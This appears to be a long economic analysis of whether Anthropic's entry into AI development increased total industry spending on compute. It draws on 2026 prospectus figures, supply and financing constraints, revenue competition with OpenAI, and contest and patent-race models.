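| Long-term compute contracts | 12 to 18 months | Anthropic's usual lead time |
| Data centres on sites with power | About 6 to 30 months | TeraWulf's Kentucky lease, recorded in July 2026, delivers across 2027 and 2028 |
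| Chip, memory and packaging plants | Years | Broadcom secured parts in March 2026 for deliveries until at least 2028 |
| New grid connections and power plants | Often years | A US regulator questioned all six grid operators it oversees in June 2026 |

The figures for CoreWeave, an AI cloud company, come from Epoch AI. Those for the lease of roughly 401 megawatts at the Kentucky site come from Cape Fear Advisors.

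Advanced packaging is the manufacturing step that joins a processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which feed it data quickly. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most advanced AI chips and does much of this packaging. Anthropic's prospectus describes the company's dependence on TSMC as a significant weakness, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Broadcom develops custom AI chips with Google, OpenAI and others. Its chief executive, Hock Tan, listed packaging among the reasons that AI companies can't yet produce their own chips at scale.

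Tan also said in March that Broadcom had secured its supply chain, including high-bandwidth memory, until at least 2028, according to Techzine's *Broadcom* (2026). That helps Broadcom's customers, but it leaves less memory for other buyers until memory makers open new production lines. Memory prices were still rising in September, although HP's finance chief expected the increases to slow, according to an article linked in Millward's *Broadcom Q3 Results* (2026). HP makes personal computers, so laptop buyers may pay part of the cost of the AI expansion.

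By September, data centre space had become a limit too. "We can ship significantly more," Tan told analysts, but he wasn't sure that customers would have data centres ready in time. Broadcom's sales forecast allowed for both this and uncertain supplies, Millward reports. Some analysts had found the forecast low, so Tan had a reason to point to problems outside his company. If he was right about the data centres, most of the extra chips from a larger order in 2026 would have gone into storage.

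A usable site needs a large power connection, permits and electrical equipment. In the US, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered six regional grid operators on 18 June 2026 to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centres and other large users, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). Anthropic had promised in February to bring new generation online, use less power at peak times and pay for all the grid upgrades needed to connect its data centres. It was still working out how to apply these promises to capacity it leases in existing data centres. Paying for upgrades removes one objection to a connection, but it doesn't speed up the delivery of transformers.

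Developers can avoid part of the wait by generating their own electricity. In November, the Financial Times reported a $3.4 billion agreement on gas-fired generators for Anthropic. Observer notes that Reuters could not independently verify the report. Developers can also take over power connections from another industry. TeraWulf, Cipher and Hut 8, which are building data centres for Anthropic's use, all began as Bitcoin miners.

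Local opposition is harder to assess. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that changing public attitudes to data centres could affect its access to electricity and water. It also says permits and legal challenges could delay power connections, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026). Companies try to list every plausible risk in a prospectus, so these warnings don't show that opponents have stopped any of Anthropic's sites. A lawsuit could still delay a site by years, and more spending would do little to shorten the delay.

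### What $900 billion of orders can build

In the longer term, large orders give suppliers a reason to expand. Anthropic's purchase commitments, excluding leases, rose from $55 billion at the end of 2025 to about $314 billion, according to Hindustan Times. Only $70.7 billion of its $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, or about 8 percent, was due in the year to September 2027, and Observer reports that much of the rest extends through 2045. Most of the supply these orders might create therefore did not yet exist in 2026.

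Whether a supplier builds to fill an order depends partly on whether the customer can cancel it. An earlier draft of the prospectus listed at least $518 billion in commitments by Anthropic. About 80 percent of that was either non-cancelable or payable whether or not Anthropic used the capacity, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* (2026).

| Supplier | Amount | Can Anthropic leave? |
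|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (leases of Google's chips) | About $161 billion | Only on default |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | On 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Google | About $121 billion | Only if Google breaches the contract |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | Only if Amazon breaches the contract |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | Only on breach or undelivered capacity |

These terms come from Tom's Hardware, and the higher Google figure comes from Hindustan Times. A bank can lend against Amazon's ten years of minimum payments, but a contract that Anthropic can end with three months' notice is a poor basis for building a power station.

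The loans behind Anthropic's leases are the clearest evidence that its promises produce new machines. According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), investors led by funds that Apollo manages committed $34.5 billion of debt to a new company set up to buy more than a gigawatt of TPUs, Google's AI chips, and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent repays the debt. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, has promised to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives.

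The buildings have similar financing. Before construction began, companies at five sites borrowed $15.2 billion to build 1.43 gigawatts of data-centre capacity. Fluidstack, a cloud company, will rent the capacity and pass it on to Anthropic, and Google has agreed to cover some of the losses if Fluidstack doesn't pay. Unlike the rent for Colossus 1, these contracts led directly to new capacity.

They may also make it easier for rivals to expand. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone describe the TPU loan as the first transaction on a platform for more than 20 gigawatts through 2028, a total that is still only planned. The intended users include both Anthropic and OpenAI. If Anthropic's payments show lenders that such loans are safe, OpenAI could borrow more cheaply for its own chips.

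Lenders accepted 8.5 percent interest on the riskiest part of the first TPU loan. By October, Blackstone funds were planning to put $9 billion into debt for another 1.5 gigawatts of TPUs at a yield above 10 percent, according to 吕 (2026) in *OpenAI抢跑融资、Anthropic账单压顶*. The terms of the two deals may differ, but the rise suggests that each further gigawatt was becoming more expensive to finance.

### Chips from companies other than Nvidia

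Anthropic relies more than most developers on chips that Nvidia doesn't make. In October 2025 it announced that it would use up to one million of Google's TPUs and bring more than a gigawatt online by the end of 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic announces massive AI chip deal with Google*. In April 2026 it agreed to use about 3.5 gigawatts more from 2027, provided its business continues to do well, according to Verdict's *Broadcom expands chip deals with Google and Anthropic* (2026). Its agreement with Amazon that month covers up to 5 gigawatts of Trainium, Amazon's AI chip, according to the investment firm InterCapital (2026). Trainium chips at Amazon's Indiana campus already supplied roughly 40 percent of Anthropic's estimated compute at the end of 2025.

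These orders coincided with a large increase in production. Toyo Keizai's *半導体大手ブロードコム決算に見る｢AI計算資源｣の主役交代* (2026) reports that Broadcom shipped more than 3.5 times as many custom AI chips between May and July 2026 as a year earlier, and that Anthropic overtook Google as its largest customer. In March, Tan had linked the expansion to particular customers' plans, which he said Broadcom had secured the supplies to meet. Anthropic planned to go from one gigawatt in 2026 to three in 2027, while OpenAI planned a little over one gigawatt in 2027 and Meta several.

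However, more TPUs don't necessarily mean more AI chips in total. TPUs, Trainium, Nvidia's processors and AMD's all depend on TSMC's factories and on high-bandwidth memory from a few manufacturers. When these suppliers are at capacity, an extra TPU can mean one fewer Nvidia chip. Buying from Google and Amazon avoids Nvidia's queue and profit margin, but not the shortages further up the supply chain. Demand for non-Nvidia chips probably increased total supply mainly by leading TSMC and the memory makers to add capacity, which takes years.

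Anthropic may also have used chips that its rivals were not ready to use. Each type of chip needs its own software, and few developers had written it for Trainium. Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, said in the company's presentation to investors that adapting Claude to a new chip used to take dozens of engineers months. He said one of Anthropic's models had recently done the work for AMD's chips in three days (quoted in Willison, 2026). Brown was promoting a share sale, but if his claim is broadly right, rivals with similar models will soon be able to use almost any chip, and Anthropic would then compete with them for every chip.

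### Whether someone else would have placed the same orders

A sceptic can reply that suppliers might have expanded just as much if Anthropic had never existed, because other buyers would have taken the chips. According to Quartz (2026), OpenAI had told its investors that it planned to have 30 gigawatts of capacity by 2030, and its capital plan included around $600 billion for chips and data centres by the end of the decade. Google also needs TPUs for its own models.

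In the worked example, this means that supply is fixed. If the entrant disappears, its 10 units go back to the existing buyers and production doesn't change. Over several months, the sceptic is mostly right. The chips running in 2026 came largely from production that suppliers had planned earlier, and with renters paying 30 percent more, somebody else would have used most of them. But if supply has an elasticity of 2, other buyers take up only 2 of the 10 units, and suppliers never make the other 8. The sceptic would also be right about the next five years only if shortages of factories or electricity lasted that long, or if rivals wanted the extra machines at nearly the old price.

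Google would have found it hard to replace Anthropic's orders at Broadcom. Anthropic had become a larger customer than Google, so Google would have had to more than double its own purchases. Epoch AI notes that capital expenditure already took most of the operating profits of the hyperscalers leading the expansion, so Google would probably have had to borrow more. Google also chose to let a competitor have the TPUs, which suggests that it preferred the income from at least some of its chips to using them itself.

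The lenders' caution also counts against the sceptic. TPUs are riskier to lease to a new customer than Nvidia's chips because fewer companies use them, according to a ratings analyst cited in UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026). For a second chip deal, worth $63 billion, Broadcom accepted a possible liability of about $43 billion if Anthropic fails to pay. Lenders would have little need for such a guarantee if OpenAI or Google were certain to take the machines. But Anthropic is most likely to default during a general collapse in demand for AI, when nobody else would want them. So the guarantee is weaker evidence about what would have happened if Anthropic had never existed and demand had stayed strong.

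OpenAI was the more willing buyer. In the same memo to investors, it described Anthropic's caution about buying compute as "underestimating how fast demand would arrive". It expected to have more than ten gigawatts within about a year, compared with seven or eight for Anthropic by the end of 2027. But by early December 2026, OpenAI's autumn funding round had raised only about $11 billion of the $30 billion it first sought, according to the Financial Times. To take on Anthropic's orders as well, it would have needed much more revenue, most likely from the customers who were paying for Claude.

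## Customers: taking rivals' revenue or enlarging the market

A developer can spend customer revenue directly on compute, and can also use its sales to persuade investors and lenders to provide more money. An entrant that takes customers from its rivals reduces what those rivals can afford to spend, while one that finds new customers brings in money the industry would not otherwise have had.

OpenAI's managers faced this problem in early 2026. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, worried that the company might be unable to pay for future compute if revenue didn't grow fast enough, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI misses revenue targets as Anthropic and Google close in*. Board members also questioned Sam Altman's strategy of committing to ever more capacity. Friar and Altman denied that they disagreed.

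### The business-stealing share

Business stealing is the part of an entrant's sales that rivals would otherwise have made. Call this share s. If the entrant earns 10, its rivals earn 10s less than they would have without it. Suppose every developer spends 80 cents of each dollar it earns on compute. The 80 cents is an assumption, not an estimate. The entrant then spends 8 on compute and its rivals spend 8s less, so total spending rises by

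8 − 8s = 8(1 − s)

| s | Change in rivals' revenue | Change in total compute spending |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −10 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −5 | +4 |
| 0 | 0 | +8 |
| −0.25 | +2.5 | +10 |

Dividing by the entrant's 8 gives an additionality ratio of 1 − s for this channel alone. In the last row, the entrant's success leads customers to buy more from its rivals too, so s is negative.

Rivals can lose revenue without losing customers. If OpenAI offers a discount to keep a company that was considering Claude, the discount is part of the 10s.

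The result changes if developers spend different fractions of their revenue on compute. Anthropic spent about 57 cents of each dollar of revenue on compute in the first nine months of 2026. If its rivals would have spent 80 cents, each dollar that moves from them to Anthropic lowers compute spending by about 23 cents. Total spending then falls if s, the share of Anthropic's revenue taken from rivals, exceeds 0.57 / 0.80, or about 0.71.

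The effect on rivals' spending is also slow. Developers order much of their compute a year or more ahead, so a rival that loses a customer today still has to pay for the compute it has already ordered. Its losses grow first, and it orders less later only if investors won't fund those losses.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI earned in 2026

Anthropic's revenue was too small to matter much to its rivals before 2025. *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) puts its revenue at $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025. OpenAI's revenue was $3.7 billion in 2024, according to Mediafax's *Anthropic explodează*, so even if Anthropic had taken all its sales that year from OpenAI, the loss would have been about a tenth of OpenAI's revenue.

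The next table, in billions of dollars, shows how quickly this changed. Anthropic's results come from its prospectus, as reported in Rijo's (2026) *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* and The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3*. OpenAI's come from Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Is Public* and Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*. The split of Anthropic's compute costs between the first two quarters is calculated from figures in Tom's Hardware.

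| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs | 3.4 | 5.6 | 9.9 |
| Anthropic's operating result | −1.7 | +1.0 | −0.6 |
| OpenAI's revenue | 5.7 | 6.7 | 10.0 |
| OpenAI's adjusted operating result | Not reported | −10.1 | −10.9 |

The two operating results are not directly comparable because OpenAI's excludes pay in shares, while Anthropic's third-quarter loss includes $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations. Anthropic made a profit of $2.5 billion that quarter by its own adjusted measure.

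In 2025 Anthropic's compute bill was well above its revenue, and investors covered the difference. In the first half of 2026 the company had $3.4 billion left over after operating costs and capital expenditure, according to OnlyCFO's *Anthropic's S-1*. OpenAI still depends on investors. Its revenue rose by $3.3 billion between the second and third quarters, but its costs, excluding stock-based compensation, rose by about $4.1 billion. As long as investors are willing to fund its losses, OpenAI therefore doesn't have to cut spending by a dollar for every dollar of revenue it loses.

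### Gross and net revenue

The different treatment of cloud sales makes Anthropic's lead in revenue look larger than it is. Anthropic reports these sales gross, counting the full amount customers pay as revenue and the cloud company's fee as an expense. OpenAI reports sales through Microsoft's cloud net, counting only its own 20 percent share, as The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic before the IPO* explains. OpenAI's reported revenue from direct sales includes the 20 percent it pays Microsoft. Gross and net reporting both follow American accounting rules.

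The difference is large because sales through cloud companies made up 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. If that share held in the third quarter, counting only 20 percent of those sales would have reduced Anthropic's revenue from $17.0 billion to about $10.4 billion, almost level with OpenAI's.

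However, how much a developer can spend on compute depends on the revenue it keeps, and Anthropic keeps much more than 20 percent of its cloud sales. Cloud providers took about 16 cents per dollar in 2025, according to a Reuters estimate in Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). Fees to all of Anthropic's sales partners then rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026, reaching at least 17 percent of its total revenue. If that share held, Anthropic kept about $14 billion of its third-quarter revenue. That is still well ahead of OpenAI, which kept about $8 billion if it still paid Microsoft 20 percent on nearly all its sales.

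### Signs that Anthropic took customers

OpenAI missed an internal revenue target for the first quarter of 2026, after missing its goal of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025. The Decoder attributes this mainly to competition from Google's Gemini chatbot and from Anthropic. It cites a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic was taking market share from OpenAI in coding and among businesses.

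A missed target is weak evidence of how much business Anthropic took, because OpenAI set the target itself and may have set it too high. Google probably contributed more than Anthropic to the shortfall in ChatGPT users. Claude's consumer traffic was only 2 percent of ChatGPT's in May 2025, according to Mediafax, which cites the web-analytics firm Similarweb.

Surveys of businesses show a clearer shift. In late 2025, The Tech Portal's *Anthropic lays the groundwork for $300Bn IPO* put Anthropic's share of enterprise use at 32 percent, OpenAI's at 25 percent and Google's at 20 percent. Quartz later put Anthropic's share of American enterprise spending on AI at 40 percent and reported that OpenAI's had fallen from 50 to 27 percent. Neither outlet names its source, but both sets of figures appear to come from Menlo Ventures, which has a stake in Anthropic and so an interest in results that favour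 the company.

Even if the surveys are accurate, a smaller share doesn't mean smaller sales. If the market had only doubled while OpenAI's share fell from 50 to 27 percent, OpenAI would still have sold 8 percent more. The surveys are more useful for estimating where Anthropic's customers would have gone without it. Excluding Anthropic's share, OpenAI had 27 of the remaining 60 percentage points, or 45 percent. A simple assumption is that OpenAI would have won the same 45 percent of what Anthropic's customers would still have spent. That could be too low or too high, because a company that chose Claude for coding might otherwise have turned mostly to OpenAI or to a smaller specialist.

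For 2025, the assumption implies a large loss in one part of OpenAI's business and a modest loss overall. DonanımHaber's *Anthropic, 2028'de 70 milyar dolar gelir hedefliyor* reports expected 2025 sales of $3.8 billion for Anthropic and $1.8 billion for OpenAI from their APIs, which let customers build the models into their own software. Another 45 percent of Anthropic's API sales, or $1.7 billion, would have nearly doubled OpenAI's API business but added only 13 percent to its total revenue of about $13 billion.

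The overlap between the two companies' customers has since grown. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in autumn 2026 that businesses now provide most of its revenue, according to Dir.bg's *OpenAI губи над 10 млрд. долара за тримесечие въпреки рекордните приходи*. A dollar of Anthropic's 2026 sales is therefore more likely than a dollar of its 2024 sales to be one that would otherwise have gone to OpenAI.

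OpenAI can also take customers back. Khaleej Times cites September data from Ramp, which tracks companies' expenses. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had about 13 percent of the enterprise AI spending that Ramp tracked, and Anthropic's Claude Fable had about 8 percent. These are shares for single models, and both companies sell several. Switching is easy for many buyers. Muppidi and Hirsch report in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* that many of Anthropic's customers have no long-term contract, and that five customers provided roughly a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

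Meta, itself a frontier developer, is one of Anthropic's largest customers. Meta has been looking for ways to use Claude less as its own models improve. Its payments to Anthropic are transfers within the industry, and some of that money might otherwise have paid for Meta's own compute.

### Signs that the market grew

Anthropic earned $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, more than twice what OpenAI earned in all of 2025, so most of this can't be money that customers were already paying OpenAI. If Anthropic took that money from OpenAI and other rivals, it came from growth they would otherwise have had.

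OpenAI's revenue target for 2026 was $30 billion. By the end of September it had earned $22.4 billion, so it would reach the target even if its fourth-quarter revenue fell by a fifth from the third. Anthropic had forecast $15.2 billion for 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap*, and exceeded that by $18 billion with a quarter still to go. This unexpected revenue did not stop OpenAI from getting close to its target early. OpenAI could still have lost sales beyond its target to Anthropic, since demand was stronger than either company had planned for. OpenAI had also already allowed for competition from Anthropic in its target.

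Most of Anthropic's growth seems to have come from customers who bought much more. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, the company reported net revenue retention of about 900 percent, which means existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. The number of customers spending at least $100,000 a year rose from 950 to 11,900. A company whose Claude bill goes from $100,000 to $900,000 has probably found new uses for AI, because few companies had an AI budget that large to move from a rival.

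Coding agents are the main new use. These programs write, test and correct software over many steps, so an employee who runs one can use far more compute than someone asking a chatbot questions. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, reached annualised revenue of about $1 billion in late 2025, according to DonanımHaber, and $2.5 billion by February 2026. An analyst in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* calls Claude Code the biggest driver of the company's growth.

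OpenAI has gained from this market too. Its coding agent, Codex, was attracting more users by spring 2026. If companies began paying for such tools because of Claude Code, Anthropic created part of Codex's revenue, which lowers s. But without Anthropic, OpenAI or Google might well have built the first popular coding agent a few months later. In that case, Anthropic brought the spending forward without adding much to it in the long run.

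Many customers also buy from several AI developers. Vercel is a platform that sends software developers' requests to different models. Open models, which anyone can download and run, handled more than half of its text in August 2026, up from 13 percent in April, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. Anthropic still received nearly two thirds of the money spent on the platform. Customers may be using cheap models for routine work and Claude for difficult tasks, in which case a sale by one AI developer needn't replace a sale by another.

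A customer that buys from several developers may also be dividing a fixed budget between them. Khaleej Times reports that in a Capgemini study, 59 percent of executives at large companies planned to use more open models over the next year, as AI costs exceeded their budgets. A company that has reached its budget limit can spend more on Claude only by spending less on another supplier.

Shortages of compute reduce business stealing, at least for a while. A rival with more customers than it can serve loses little when one leaves, because another customer uses the freed capacity. Anthropic says it has consistently been in that position. OpenAI was probably less short of compute, since it was cutting prices to attract customers.

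There appear to be no published estimates of s for Anthropic. As an illustration, if customers would otherwise have spent half of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue on other developers, and OpenAI had won 45 percent of that half, OpenAI's revenue would have been about $3.8 billion higher. Even before the cost of serving those customers, this would have covered only about a third of OpenAI's adjusted operating loss.

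### Price cuts

Competition also lowers prices. OpenAI cut the price of one flagship model to a fifth of its previous level in July 2026, and Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20 percent in September. A month later OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra at half the price of two of its other models, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). Jin reports that OpenAI made its cuts to gain market share as it tried to catch up with Anthropic among business customers.

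A lower price brings in less money per task but can lead customers to run many more tasks, so its effect on revenue depends on the elasticity of demand. The table shows a 20 percent price cut at three assumed elasticities, both for a case where each task needs as much compute as before and for one where the developer could afford the cut because its model had become 20 percent more efficient.

| Elasticity | Use | Revenue | Compute to serve customers, same efficiency | Compute to serve customers, 20% more efficient |
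|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +12% | −11% | +12% | −11% |
| 1 | +25% | 0 | +25% | 0 |
| 2 | +56% | +25% | +56% | +25% |

In the first row, where efficiency is unchanged, the developer needs more compute to serve its customers but has less money to pay for it, so it has to raise more capital or cut back on training. Serving customers is the smaller part of Anthropic's compute bill, so a price war could increase the compute developers use to serve customers and still reduce the total.

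Demand in 2026 looked more like the last row. OpenAI told investors that cutting the prices of its cheaper models had increased use, according to The Straits Times. *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026) lists the price cuts among the reasons for its strong third quarter, along with new models, products for businesses and agents. Because these changes came together, we can't separate the effect of the price cuts from the rest using that quarter's results.

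Anthropic says that in September it lowered prices, improved efficiency and preserved its margins. The cost of a typical task fell by about 40 percent from Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5. If compute per task fell by the same proportion, customers could run about 67 percent more tasks before Anthropic needed more compute.

It is unclear how much Anthropic contributed to the fall in prices. Hürriyet Daily News cites Morningstar's estimate that the price of a given amount of AI text at a given quality fell 97 percent between the end of 2024 and autumn 2026, from $17 to 50 cents. Better chips and software would have lowered it anyway, and open models put pressure on every company that charges for access. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, sells Kimi K3.1 Pro for half the price of Opus 5.5. OpenAI would have had reasons to cut its prices even without Anthropic.

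Competition for customers could become much fiercer if demand grows more slowly. Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed from 144 percent to 47 percent in the third quarter. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* raises the possibility that demand for Claude Code is nearing saturation. Anthropic's five largest compute deals will cost an estimated $103 billion a year on average once suppliers deliver the capacity, compared with annualised revenue of $81 billion at the end of October.

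Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, while many of its payments for compute are fixed. A developer that must pay for machines even when they are idle gains from almost any sale that covers the small extra cost of running them. In a stagnant market, Anthropic would have good reason to cut prices sharply to win OpenAI's customers, and OpenAI would have the same reason to cut prices in return.

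## What economic theory predicts when a competitor joins a race

Scarce capital, scarce chips and lost customers limit how much rivals can spend. A new competitor can also change how much they want to spend, even when money and chips are plentiful. Economists study this decision with models of contests, in which firms spend money to win a prize and the losers don't recover what they spent. Whether each rival spends more or less after a competitor enters depends on a few of the model's assumptions, and what we know about AI developers helps in choosing between some of them.

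### A contest between equal firms

The standard model comes from the economist Gordon Tullock, who used it to study lobbying and other fights over a fixed sum. Corchón's *The theory of contests* solves the model for any number of firms.

Suppose n equal firms compete for a prize worth V, and each chooses its budget without seeing the others'. A firm's chance of winning is its share of all the money spent, so a firm that spends 30 out of a total of 100 has a 30 percent chance. (The prize can also be a market that the firms divide, in which case this firm gets 30 percent of it.) If one firm spends x and its rivals together spend Y, its expected profit is

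V·x / (x + Y) − x

An extra dollar raises the firm's expected winnings by V·Y / (x + Y)². The firm keeps adding dollars until the last one brings in exactly one dollar:

V·Y / (x + Y)² = 1

Because the firms are equal, Y is (n − 1)x. Substituting this gives

spending per firm = (n − 1)V / n²

total spending = (n − 1)V / n

In the table, V is 100. The last column shows the additionality ratio A, which is the rise in total spending divided by the newest firm's spending.

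| Firms | Spending per firm | Total | Expected profit per firm | A for the newest firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 100 | – |
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 | 2 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 11.1 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 18.75 | 75 | 6.25 | 0.44 |

The first rival doubles its own effect, because it forces a firm that had been spending nothing to defend the prize. The third firm spends 22.2, but the two others each cut their budgets from 25 to 22.2, so the total rises by only 16.7. For a firm that enters a field of n, the ratio is

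A = (n + 1) / n²

For a fifth firm, A is 0.31. Anthropic was one of five large developers at the end of 2025, and if all five had been equal, removing it would have lowered total spending from 80 to 75, or by about 6 percent. If OpenAI and DeepMind were the only other serious contenders in 2021, Anthropic was the third firm and A was higher, at 0.75.

The model includes only the money firms spend to beat each other. A real monopolist would still have to build a product, and so would every entrant. If each firm must pay a fixed sum b to take part, A for the fifth firm becomes (b + 5) / (b + 16), which is closer to 1. With five firms, each expects a profit of 4 before paying b, so no firm would choose to be the fifth if b were above 4. A is therefore at most 0.45.

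Other changes to the model don't change the ratio. Corchón also covers contests in which money matters less, because a firm's chance of winning depends on its spending raised to a power below 1. *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (2026) covers firms whose costs rise faster than their output, as they might when chips are short. It gives total spending as (n − 1)V / (γn), where γ measures how steeply costs rise. If γ is 2, every budget in the table and the total halve, so A stays the same.

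The ratio does change when a small lead in spending nearly decides the race. If a firm's chance of winning depends on the square of its spending or a higher power, two equal firms already spend the full value of the prize together, as *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) notes. A third equal firm then adds nothing to the total, so A is zero. *A General Framework for Studying Contests* (Bastani, Giebe and Gürtler, 2019) shows that uncertainty about the firms' skills can also overturn the standard results on how the number of contestants affects each one's effort.

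### Leaders and laggards

Frontier developers are not equal. For unequal firms, the condition above still gives each firm's best reply to whatever its rivals spend together:

x = √(VY) − Y

With V at 100, the replies are as follows.

| Rivals' combined spending | Best reply |
|---|---|
| 4 | 16 |
| 16 | 24 |
| 25 | 25 |
| 36 | 24 |
| 64 | 16 |
| 100 | 0 |

A firm's best reply to its rivals' total spending rises until that total reaches V/4, then falls. At the peak, the firm spends as much as all its rivals combined. It therefore responds to more spending by rivals with a larger budget only if it already outspends them all combined. Economists call rivals' spending a strategic complement to the firm's own in that case, and a strategic substitute when the firm spends less than its rivals combined.

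Suppose a leader pays $1 for progress that costs its only follower $3. Under Corchón's equations for unequal firms, each spends 18.75, and the leader wins three times out of four. If a second follower enters with the same costs as the first, the leader raises its budget to 20.4, but the first follower makes a larger cut, to 12.2. The entrant also spends 12.2, so the total rises from 37.5 to 44.9, and A is 0.60.

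No frontier developer was in that leader's position at the end of 2025, at least in compute. OpenAI, the largest, had about 28 percent of the compute that Epoch AI attributes to the five developers, or 35 percent if Anthropic's is excluded. Under this model, each of the other four should have responded to Anthropic by spending less than it otherwise would have. Consumer chatbots may be an exception. ChatGPT dominated that market for years, so OpenAI might have responded to a challenger there by spending more.

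Firms don't always choose their budgets at the same time, though. *Strategic Behavior in Contests* (Dixit, 1987) examines what happens when one firm can commit to a budget before the others. A favourite that moves first commits to more than it would otherwise spend, since this discourages the underdog, whereas an underdog that moves first commits to less so that the favourite will also spend less. When many firms compete and none has a better than even chance of winning, any firm that can commit early has a reason to commit to more than it otherwise would.

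The frontier developers resemble the last case, because a public ten-year compute contract that the customer can't cancel is about as firm a commitment as a company can make. *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) shows that the order of moves can change total spending. If three equal firms choose their budgets one after another, each seeing the earlier choices, they spend 78.9 in total, compared with 66.7 if they choose at the same time.

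Working backwards from the last mover's reply gives budgets of 35.9 for the first firm, 26.3 for the second and 16.7 for the third. Without the third firm, the other two would spend 25 each, whether they moved together or in turn. The third firm therefore raises the total by 28.9 while spending only 16.7 itself, which makes A 1.73, compared with 0.75 when all three choose at once. The first two firms raise their budgets because they know that a third is coming and that it will spend less if it sees that they have spent more.

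Incumbents can spend more to discourage an entrant only if they expect it to enter. OpenAI could hardly have set its 2020 budget to discourage Anthropic in particular. By 2025 it could see a competitor that was still signing contracts, so the mechanism is plausible from then on. The effect is also temporary, because once the entrant has made its own commitments, less of its spending can still be discouraged.

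In a race with many rounds, a firm that falls behind has to win several rounds just to draw level, so it may give up, and the leader can then slow down. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) proves that this discouragement keeps the firms' expected total spending below the value of the prize. The upper limit on spending approaches the prize's full value when even the shortest possible race is very long.

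These predictions assume that firms judge their chances correctly. *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (2025) shows that contestants who overrate themselves can together spend more than the prize is worth, if there are enough of them and they are overconfident enough. Overconfidence also makes entry look more attractive. It is plausible in an industry where several chief executives each expect to build the most important technology in history, but nobody can measure it until the race is over.

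### Paying up front or paying until someone wins

Patent race models also account for timing. Firms look for the same invention, the first to find it wins the prize, and a firm that spends more is likely to find it sooner. Two models from around 1980 make opposite predictions about the effect of entry because they differ in one assumption about costs.

In Loury (1979), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, a firm pays for its research once, at the start. Let h(x) be the rate at which a firm that spends x makes the discovery, so that a rate of 0.5 means one discovery every two years on average. Let a be the combined rate of its rivals, r the interest rate and V the value of winning. The firm chooses x to maximise

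V·h(x) / (a + h(x) + r) − x

Another rival lowers each existing firm's chance of making the discovery first, which reduces the firm's expected winnings but not its costs. Once there are at least two firms, each new one therefore leads the others to invest less. The discovery still comes sooner because more firms are looking.

In Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, x is a yearly cost that firms pay until somebody wins. Leaving aside a fixed entry fee, the firm now maximises

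(V·h(x) − x) / (a + h(x) + r)

An additional rival makes the prize harder for each firm to win, but it also shortens the time each firm has to pay for research, because the race ends sooner. A firm that works slowly will almost certainly lose to a faster rival, and a firm that works quickly won't have to pay the higher yearly cost for long. Each firm therefore responds to new rivals by spending more per year.

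This comparison of the two assumes a prize of 100, an interest rate of 10 percent and the same research technology, with h(x) equal to the square root of x divided by 10. All the figures are illustrative.

| Firms | Up front: each | Up front: total | Yearly: each | Yearly: total | Yearly version: expected total over the whole race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.3 | 24.6 | 12.9 | 25.8 | 35.9 |
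| 3 | 10.5 | 31.6 | 16.7 | 50.2 | 40.9 |
| 4 | 8.9 | 35.5 | 18.7 | 75.0 | 43.3 |

When firms pay up front, the third firm has an A of 0.67. When they pay by the year, its A is 1.46 in yearly spending, a strong crowding-in effect, because both incumbents speed up. But the third firm also shortens the race's expected length from 17 months to 10, so its A over the whole race is only 0.36, which is mostly crowding out.

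Compute contracts look more like Loury's model. Most of Anthropic's commitments are binding, so Anthropic would still have to pay for them if OpenAI built a decisive system next year. Lee and Wilde's assumption better fits short-term rentals and contracts with a short notice period, such as Anthropic's with SpaceXAI.

A developer that loses can also rent its machines to others, as xAI did with Colossus 1. The more of their cost it expects to recover that way, the more closely it resembles a firm in Lee and Wilde's model. But if one company won the race outright, many machines would come onto the market at once, and their rents would probably fall.

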